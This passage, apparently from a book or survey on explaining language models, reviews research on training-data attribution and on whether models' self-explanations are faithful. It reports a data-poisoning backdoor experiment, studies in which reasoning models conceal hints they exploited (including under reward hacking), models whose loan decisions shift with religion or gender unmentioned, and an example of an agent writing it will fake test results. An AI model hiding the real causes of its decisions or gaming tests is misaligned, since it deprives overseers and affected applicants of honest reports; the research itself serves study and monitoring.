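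Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that it ended at a bowl-shaped minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a basic error in these methods. The formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum over from earlier steps. Correcting this raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B. The results were best at low learning rates, where each step is small and a linear approximation is more accurate. These figures look much better than 0.36, but they come from a narrower test. The researchers left an example out of a single update and replayed the rest of the run unchanged, which excluded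 most of the randomness of training from the comparison.

### Cause, support and shared words

People who say that a document is "behind" a sentence may mean that it caused the model to write the sentence, supports the sentence, or contains the same words. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "contributive" for attribution to causes and "corroborative" for attribution to supporting sources. A contributive source has to come from the training data, but a corroborative source can be any document. It remains corroborative if a different model writes the same sentence, because support depends only on the content of the two texts. The following invented documents show how, for the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", some of these claims can be true of a document when others are false.

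| Document | May have caused the sentence | Supports it | Contains the same words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training article that calls Curie "a native of Warsaw" | Yes | Yes | No |
| An encyclopedia entry with the same sentence, written after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| A training article about other Polish scientists from Warsaw | Yes | No | No |
| A training quiz: "True or false: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" | Yes | No | Yes |

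The article about other scientists is a plausible example. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who traced facts in language models found influential documents that helped through general associations between names and relations without stating the fact.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds wording a model's answer shares with its training data. It works on OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes, and searches all of the data, which run to trillions of tokens. A plain scan would take far too long, so the system uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the system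 starts at each new word of the answer, finds the longest stretch from there that occurs verbatim in the data, and trims it so that it doesn't end in the middle of a word. It then discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one and shows the user the rest with their source documents. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

The paper presents this only as a way to explore where a model *may* have learned a sequence of words. A long, unusual match is decent evidence that the model saw the passage. It is weaker evidence that the passage influenced the output, since the model might have written the same words without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that for translation, poetry or reasoning, the matches don't explain how the model combined its sources.

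Exact matching also fails when the model changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer came first. On a standard measure of how high the true source ranks, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a method that compares sets of small fingerprints.

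*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Few of the tokens matched the training data verbatim. Of those that did, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. The decision is presumably only a word or two long, so its small share of the matches is little evidence that the model copies its reasoning but not its decisions.

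### Keyword search against gradients

Keyword search often does better than influence scores at finding the documents a model learned a fact from, even though influence scores are meant to track causes and keyword search tracks only words. The usual keyword baseline is BM25, a search-engine formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 has beaten gradient methods on some published benchmarks and lost to them on others, and that the benchmarks differ in so many ways that nobody could identify the reason.

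The researchers built a benchmark in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value or a rule that sends stalled vehicles to a particular queue. Because these facts appear only in the fine-tuning documents, the researchers know which documents the model learned each one from. If N documents contain a fact, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

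TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90 percent of the documents when each function had one, but under 10 percent when each had 50 with different wording. EK-FAC, another gradient method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones. No gradient method exceeded 32 percent on the sorting rules. BM25, which matches keywords, did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name and each rule had distinctive words.

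Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual loss. Its gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned the fact, p for the crucial word may be 0.99, which makes the factor 0.01. For an unpredictable filler word with a p of 0.2, the factor is 0.8. The words that carry the fact therefore contribute least to the gradient, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. When the researchers removed the factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, six methods improved by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

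But this benchmark rewards finding every document that states the fact, which is different from measuring the leave-one-out effect. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one should change almost nothing, so a low score for each is arguably the right answer to the counterfactual question. The same problem arises when two retrieved passages give the same release date. A reader who wants to know where the model got its fact probably wants all 50 documents, and a test that rewards finding them measures whether documents support the fact as well as whether they caused the model's answer.

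Yu and colleagues also ran a test without this weakness. On an older set of real facts, they removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 8 percent with the original TRAK and by 40 percent with the corrected loss. For EK-FAC, it fell by 30 percent without the changes and by 46 percent with both. The model therefore depended on the documents that the corrected scores ranked highest, though all the answers in the study are a single token long.

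### What happens when someone deletes the documents

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores predict the effect of changing the fine-tuning data. They studied four open models with one to seven billion parameters, focusing mainly on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no answer. They ranked the training examples by estimated influence, took the top and bottom 2.5 percent, and retrained each model with those examples deleted, counted twice, or rewritten so that the response taught abstention or its opposite. Deleting or double-counting the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, but rewriting them had strong effects.

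They repeated the test on refusals of harmful requests, using the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
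| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting the supposedly strengthening examples twice lowered the score, and doing the same with the supposedly weakening ones raised it. Both changes are about as small as those from random examples, so probably neither had a detectable effect. Rewriting the examples selected by influence, however, did more damage than rewriting random ones. This is useful to a developer who wants to change the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the model refuses, because the model had learned from the examples as they were before the rewriting.

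Rosser and Lee reported something similar in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They filtered out the fine-tuning examples that showed a given trait, such as bold formatting, a liberal lean or the phrase "your feelings are valid", and retrained OLMo. Most of the traits hardly changed. A reader of the post ran a quick replication and found that removing bold formatting did help when done on the right data, but could not reproduce the original gap, perhaps because the test questions differed. This particular result is therefore unsettled.

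Deleting training examples removes a behaviour when a small group of them is its only source. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 school science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The attack worked 81 percent of the time. When they removed the 500 examples that a trajectory-based method ranked highest and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5 percent, the same as when they removed the 500 planted examples themselves. A refusal habit probably has many sources, including the original training, in which case no single 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data accounts for it.

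The results depended heavily on the choice of scalarizer. The method reached 0.87 when it explained the score of the answer letter, but only 0.48 when it explained the average loss over the whole response, on a scale where a random ranking gets about 0.1 and a perfect one gets 1. In a related test, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations copied from unrelated questions. The method found the wrong answers when it used scalarizers built on the answer letter, and it was better at finding the mismatched explanations when it used one restricted to the explanation.

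### Different removals, different rankings

Li and colleagues show that attribution methods can disagree even when their effects are calculated exactly, though researchers usually blame such disagreements on approximation. They used a classifier of clothing images small enough to make exact calculation possible, and compared rankings of training examples with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the effect of slightly increasing their weight, with a tau of 0.98. For a larger increase in weight, tau fell to 0.77. It was 0.41 between rankings based on the model's raw score for a class and those based on its loss, and 0.04 between rankings based on one training step and those based on full re-optimisation.

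On a small neural network, the agreement between removal and reweighting was close to zero. That figure is somewhat suspect, because the two calculations disagreed about the direction of the effect for about nine examples in ten, while independent rankings would disagree for about half. A likely explanation is that the network had not finished training, so any re-optimisation shifted its answers in one direction, whichever example the researchers had changed. The result for the simple classifier doesn't have this problem and is enough to show that "the influence of this document" is incomplete until someone specifies the change to the data, how the model adjusts and which number the change affects.

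Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately with each other. Methods that use different kinds agreed less, and how much they agreed depended on the task. An explanation by example can therefore change a lot depending on the method that produced it.

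### Retraining as proof

Dai and colleagues ran one of the more convincing validations, on grammar. They trained five language models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. One is the agreement in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where "herself" would be wrong. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contain it and used influence functions to pick the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the data. They then retrained each model without those sentences, with the same starting parameters and data order.

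Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences ranked highest by BM25, a keyword search method, lowered accuracy less. Keyword search did well on the invented functions because each had a unique name, which grammatical patterns lack. For example, one influential sentence for the "themselves" pattern, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the same structure as the test sentence but shares hardly any words with it.

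The validation took 270 trained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours. It shows that influence functions can find a *group* of sentences that a model depends on, but not that the score of any one sentence is right. Dai and colleagues say it also doesn't establish that the scores predict the size of an effect. The models are also tiny by current standards. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways, which gives some hope that such results carry over. But they also cite a 2023 finding that larger models depend on documents that share fewer words with the query.

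### Judging attribution by its use in training

If so few people can verify an attribution, the field may need another standard. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by how well it guides decisions about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from its broad data. They want developers to use attribution to identify properties of useful data, then test those properties on new collections. They advise against simply reusing the most influential documents, since a model may have nothing left to learn from data that once helped it. They say their position fails if selecting data by these properties doesn't beat less compute-intensive methods given the same total compute, including the compute used to find the properties.

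Their example is a 2025 study of toxic language in a small model. Removing the most influential 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. When the researchers looked at single tokens, they found that the document scores mixed common function words, stray tokens in harmless text and toxic passages. Penalising only the dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during training reduced toxicity four- to tenfold.

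This is a sensible standard for developers, and it is hard to pass by producing explanations that merely look right. It is less suitable as a standard for explanation. Matlin and colleagues separate the question of which data contributed from the question of which change to the data helps, and they accept that a successful change does not confirm why it worked. A method could identify exactly the articles from which a model learned a false claim about someone and still be useless for choosing next year's training data. That person would still want to know which articles they were. The proposal includes no new experiments, so it is not yet known whether attribution passes the test.

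### When the training data are secret

Almost everything above requires the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Users of most commercial models have neither, but they can still check whether a source supports a claim, because the source need not come from the training data. Someone who doubts that Curie was born in Warsaw can look it up. For many purposes, it is more useful to know whether a claim is supported than which training documents led the model to make it.

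Questions about cause are much harder for an outsider. Outsiders can search a public collection of web text for the model's exact words, but a match only shows that the passage was available to the developer. They can also prompt the model with the opening of a suspected source. If it continues word for word through a long and obscure passage, its training data almost certainly included that text, though perhaps in a copy or a quotation. Running the attribution on an open model that produces the same claim gives a guess about the closed one. None of these methods can show that a document did *not* contribute. For that, outsiders depend on the developer and whatever records it keeps of its sources.

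### Generated images

People who trace a generated image usually want to know which artists' or photographers' pictures it draws on. The influence formula also applies to image generators if the next-token loss is replaced with the loss that the generator was trained to minimise, typically its error in removing noise from a picture. In 2024, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues instead proposed making the model unlearn the generated image, then looking for the training images that it now reproduces worse. To test a method against a known answer, researchers can fine-tune a generator on a few pictures of one object and check whether the method ranks those pictures first. As with text, one of the three claims can be true when the others are false. A near-copy in the training set is the equivalent of shared words in text, and a picture that merely looks similar may have had no effect. Style is the hardest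 to trace because thousands of pictures may share it, and removing any one of them would leave the generated image almost unchanged.

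## A model that states its own reasons

A user who wonders why a language model gave an answer will usually ask it. The reply is a self-explanation, a reason the model writes for its own output. It takes one more question instead of hundreds of reruns of the model, it works on any model that returns text, and anyone can read it. But the model writes the reason as it writes everything else, by predicting tokens, so the reason can be plausible without being faithful.

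Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide loan applications. The model can write out its reasoning before deciding, which is called chain of thought, or decide first and then add a rationale. It can also list the words in the application that mattered most, which looks like feature attribution but involves no calculation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly distinguishes highlighted words, free-text rationales and chain of thought. Besides faithfulness and plausibility, it considers utility, which is whether an explanation helps the reader do something, such as catch a wrong answer.

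### Where self-explanations fall on the old axes

A self-explanation comes after training, as a post-hoc explanation does, but the model itself produces it instead of a separate procedure. Reasoning written before the answer fits the post-hoc category even less well, because the model reads its own reasoning when it answers. If x is the prompt, c the reasoning and y the answer, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(y | x, c)

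where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. A rationale comes in the opposite order. The model samples the answer given the prompt, and then the rationale given both, so the rationale cannot have influenced the answer.

Chain of thought is at most a partial built-in explanation, because the reasoning is only one part of the model's calculation, whereas the credit scorer's formula was the whole of it. Suppose a model is deciding on a loan, and the applicant's file mentions her church. Without that sentence, the model writes "her debts are a serious concern" in 60 percent of runs and "her debts look manageable" in 40 percent. With it, the model writes each half the time. It always refuses the loan after "serious concern" and always approves it after "manageable", so mentioning the church raises her chance of approval from 40 to 50 percent, although the reasoning never refers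 to it. The reasoning controls the decision, as a researcher could show by swapping one statement for the other, but it also omits the church as a cause.

The division into local and global explanations also changes. Users can ask a language model why it refused one applicant or how it treats debt in general, and they get a paragraph either way. With the credit scorer, one could average many local contributions into a global ranking. No such calculation connects a language model's statement about one applicant with its statement about all applicants, and the two may conflict.

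### Planting a cue

Researchers can test whether an explanation is complete by adding a cause themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. Answers shifted towards these cues, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

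In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers can't treat length as a sign of thoroughness.

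Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The questions were 300 multiple-choice items from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggested answer (sycophancy), an appeal to consistency, and one that exploits the grading. The total of 41,832 runs matches each model answering every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of those with a hint.

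In these cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning least often, at 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so most often, at 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates were lowest for consistency hints (35.5 percent) and sycophancy hints (53.9 percent), although Young had expected them to be lowest for hints in metadata and hints about grading.

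These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. For example, it is unclear whether a model has acknowledged the hint if its reasoning includes "the professor suggests B, but let me check" and then settles on B. In a companion study, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since any change to a prompt can change a long chain of reasoning. In those cases, the test would wrongly count reasoning that left out the hint as unfaithful.

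A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. That seems too strong, because a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword search also counts hints that the model mentions only to dismiss. The gap still matters because a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

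*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the credit scorer example, "Your debt ratio was too high" was a true but incomplete explanation of the refusal. An incomplete explanation can still be faithful if the reasons it gives played a part in the decision. The paper adds that the test can also make the opposite error, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Still, if a hint alone changed the answer from C to B, reasoning that presents B as the result of chemistry leaves out what the reader most needs to know.

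Planted cues also have a practical weakness, because they only test a model that falls for them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal, because stronger models fall for fewer cues. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. Young's figure of 29 percent suggests that the signal has not vanished for open-weight models. Models can also reason unfaithfully without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that, on naturally worded questions, models justified systematically biased answers without mentioning the bias, or used plainly illogical steps to reach a result. Reasoning models still did this, but less often than others.

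### Changing the written reasoning

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning to test whether it contributes to the answer. Suppose a model writes "three boxes of 4 make 12, and 5 more make 17". The researchers change the 12 to 13 and have the model continue after the change. If it answers 18, it was using the written steps. If it still answers 17, it may have worked out the answer without them, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. The test can't distinguish between these two cases, although the second would be good reasoning.

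In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young, they found that this dependence varied substantially from task to task. A model can solve an easy question without any written steps, so its reasoning there may have little effect on the answer, while a long calculation may be impossible without them. Showing that a model's reasoning is faithful in this sense on one task therefore doesn't establish that it is faithful on others.

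This method doesn't work for a rationale that comes after the answer, because changing it can't affect an answer the model has already given. *FaithLM* (2024) instead adds the opposite of the rationale to the question and asks again. In its example, a model says that the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer, because similar poles push each other away. The researchers then put the statement that similar poles pull each other closer into the question, and the model changes its answer to yes. They score the explanation E of an input X by the change in the model's output f:

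S = f(X) − f(X | not E)

A high score shows that the statement is relevant to the question and that the model treats its prompt as true. It is weak evidence that the model relied on the statement when it first answered. Someone who had memorised the answer without knowing any physics would also change it if told that similar poles attract. FaithLM then rewrites the explanation repeatedly to raise its score, stopping early if the answer flips. This favours statements whose opposites are persuasive.

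### Deleting the words the model named

When a model lists the words that mattered to its answer, researchers can delete those words and see whether it can still answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested this on five models in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews, answered two sets of questions about short stories, and judged whether one text follows from another.

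Madsen and colleagues asked a model to list the words in a film review without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A program replaced those words with a redaction mark, and the model judged the redacted review in a new conversation, where "unknown" was a permitted answer. They counted the list as faithful if the model could no longer classify the review. They also had models redact the text themselves or write a counterfactual, and checked those in the same way.

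No form of explanation was reliable for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful form for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon. For the largest Llama 2, word lists worked only on the inference task and one of the story tasks, and counterfactuals only on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general. The models are several generations old, so the particular results are weak evidence about current ones.

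The test is also stricter than faithfulness requires. If a review calls a film dull, clumsy and overlong, the model may accurately report that it relied mostly on "dull" and still be able to classify the review correctly from the other two words alone. Repeated passages in a retrieval system caused the same problem for leave-one-out scores. A model can also pass the test without self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model that imitates people well enough, both in classifying reviews and in explaining those classifications, would give consistent explanations without using any information about its own workings.

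### Predicting the model's other answers

A good account of how someone decides should help others predict the next decision. Mayne and colleagues built a test on this idea that needs neither planted cues nor access to the reasoning. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and has to predict what the first model will say about a similar case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

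(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven public datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and both were realistic because they came from the data. Five predictor models made the predictions.

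Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average score was 42.8 percent on diabetes but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers limits the score because random answers can't be reliably predicted. But one Qwen model scored 35.6 percent when the highest possible score was 77.8 percent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

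Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the related case wrong after reading it. Between about 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

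The researchers also tested whether a model explains its own answers better than another model could. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores in percent for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
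| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better than those from other models in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The difference is consistent and statistically clear but small, since another model's explanation gave 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. The explanations therefore mostly convey how a capable model would probably think about such a case, and only a little of what they convey seems to depend on which model wrote them.

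*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which both human readers and language models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too. Their own cases all have two possible answers, and they consider free text an open problem. Predicting a summary would first require choosing a scalarizer.

### A language model that judges loans

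The closest comparison with the credit scorer is *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a study in which language models judged loan applications themselves. It used about 396,000 LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016, each with 21 inputs, such as income, interest rate, debt-to-income ratio and the lender's own risk grade. Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, read the inputs as a list and estimated the probability of full repayment, without any training on the data. For comparison, the researchers trained LightGBM, a program that builds boosted decision trees. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, LightGBM scored 0.73, Gemma 0.67, Llama 0.65 and Qwen 0.61.

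Because the models write a number, SHAP can explain it without a scalarizer, but the amount of computation was a difficulty. The researchers added the inputs in four random orders and used five typical applications to fill in those not yet added. This took about 440 model calls per loan, or about 110,000 calls per model for 250 loans.

They then asked each model whether a given input affects an application positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the replies with the SHAP values for two inputs. All three models replied that a higher debt-to-income ratio counts against the applicant. This matched the SHAP values for two of the models, but high ratios raised Gemma's estimates. For the lender's finer risk grade, the replies matched the SHAP values for all three. The abstract says that the self-explanations often fail to align with SHAP, whereas the analysis says that they often do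 align, with notable exceptions. Two inputs are too few to show which description is more accurate.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, gives fuller counts for four models and 12 numeric inputs on the loan task. For each input, the researchers correlated its value with its SHAP value over 250 loans. They labelled the effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral in between. The table shows for how many of the 12 inputs the model's own statement agreed with this label.

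| Model | Asked for the direction only | Asked for the direction and a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 7 |

With three possible replies, a model that guessed at random would get four right on average. It would get at least seven right about 7 percent of the time and at least eight about 2 percent, so only Gemma clearly did better than guessing. AlMarri and colleagues also tested the models on company bankruptcies and the expiry of financial licences. Averaged over all three tasks, agreement ranged from 25 to 50 percent without a reason and from 29 to 57 percent with one. They call the improvement consistent, which is true of each model's average but not of every task. On bankruptcies, for example, Mistral fell from seven matches out of 20 to four.

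They suspect that the models respond to the names of the inputs, treating "profit" as good and "liabilities" as bad regardless of how these affect the estimates. They suggest testing this by giving the inputs neutral names. When Geng and colleagues asked language models to explain *other* credit scorers, the models fell back on general knowledge about borrowers, which would fit this suspicion. Several of the models here did little better, even though they were explaining their own estimates.

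However, the prompt weakens the comparison because the models were asked what impact they thought an input would have "on the classification task". That reads as a question about loans, and a model can answer it correctly while its own estimates follow a different pattern. A person can know that tall people are not better managers and still favour them. The question was also about applicants in general. In the earlier study, the models wrote a reason with each estimate, but AlMarri and colleagues report no comparison of those reasons with the SHAP values for the same loan. A refused applicant would care most about that comparison. The SHAP values are also approximate, since four orders are few for 21 inputs. In addition, a single correlation can't describe an input that helps up to a point and then hurts.

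### Reasons missing from loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning behind individual decisions. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as loan officers for 2,500 synthetic applications. A language model proposed attributes that might matter, such as gender or tone. For each one, it wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that attribute. The researchers reported an attribute if it shifted approvals more often in one direction than the other and if the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed. Repeating the attribute without giving it as a reason did not count as citing it.

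| Version with more approvals | Models | Difference in approval rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic or racial minority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

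The applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, who had the same ratio, on the grounds that strong creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither explanation mentioned religion, but religious affiliation seems to change which argument the model writes. The invented applicant who mentioned her church was a simplified version of this case.

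These results are averages. Each version received only one response, and some decisions change by chance. A difference of 3.7 points could mean, for example, that 60 of 1,000 pairs favoured the minority applicant and 23 favoured the other. If 23 decisions can go against the pattern, perhaps a similar number of the 60 had nothing to do with religion. The study therefore shows that the stated reasons omit a factor that matters across many applicants, but it can't show that the reason given to any one applicant was false. The effects are also small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the edited versions may differ in more than the intended attribute.

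Researchers tested their method for finding unmentioned biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply a given bias and either hide it or state it. The method found 85 percent of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unmentioned biases, partly because it often commented on demographic details. In loan decisions, it mentioned these details and called them irrelevant, which the method counts as citing them. A reader would learn that the model had noticed the applicant's background but might be wrongly reassured that it made no difference.

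### Whether these texts are explanations at all

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that testing cannot turn a model's stated reasons into explanations of the model. He uses "mechanismal explanation" for an account based on the structure, training data or calculations that produced an output, and gives LIME and SHAP as examples. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the model runs again and predicts text that fits the request. If it has no access to how it produced the answer, the new text can't reflect that process, even by accident. Sarkar says the same holds when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in one prompt. He calls the results "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

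He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was in legal databases. This is good evidence that people trust a confident reply, but the false statement was about the law, not the model. Anyone with a database subscription could have checked it, but they could not have looked up how a model reached its answer.

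Sarkar's argument depends on its "if" clause. When a language model writes a rationale, its attention layers draw on the internal values it computed for the prompt and the answer, so some information about how the answer arose could reach the rationale. The evidence suggests that a little of it does, since models' own explanations have a small advantage over borrowed ones. This advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that they could have consulted. Sarkar's argument is weaker still against reasoning written before the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from that text, which makes the text at least a record of part of the process.

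However, Sarkar's view has held up fairly well as a warning about what to expect. Models usually fail to name the smallest change that would flip their own answers, and researchers who traced how one model adds two numbers found a different method from the one it described. On loan decisions, only one of four small models was clearly better than a guesser at saying which way its inputs pushed the result. Defenders of self-explanation can reply that this standard is too high. Young cites Bowen Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the computation exactly. For example, a supervisor who reads "the tests are hard, so I will fake the result" learns something important even if the text is incomplete.

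Sarkar doesn't want to abolish these texts either. He points out that people rarely explain their own behaviour by describing their neurons, and that users mostly want to know whether an output is right and how to fix it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and a language model can explain that well. He proposes that a system asked to explain itself should say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. This would suit the spreadsheet user but not the refused borrower, who wants to know what led to the decision and can't learn that from arguments the model did not use.

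Another reply to Sarkar is that developers can train models to report on themselves. Mayne and colleagues cite half a dozen studies from 2025 and 2026 in which fine-tuned models reported their own internal information more accurately. They also tested successive versions of the OLMo 3 model and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training. But training that rewards only the answer does not reward the model for reporting how it got there. According to Young, Chen's group found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

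Rewarding the report raises a different problem, because the developer can only reward the model for naming causes she already knows about. A model trained to admit that gender or a professor's hint affected its decision might have learned to report causes in general, or only those two. To find out which, she would have to test it on influences that were not in its training, such as the formal tone of a loan application.

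## Inside the model: concepts, features and circuits

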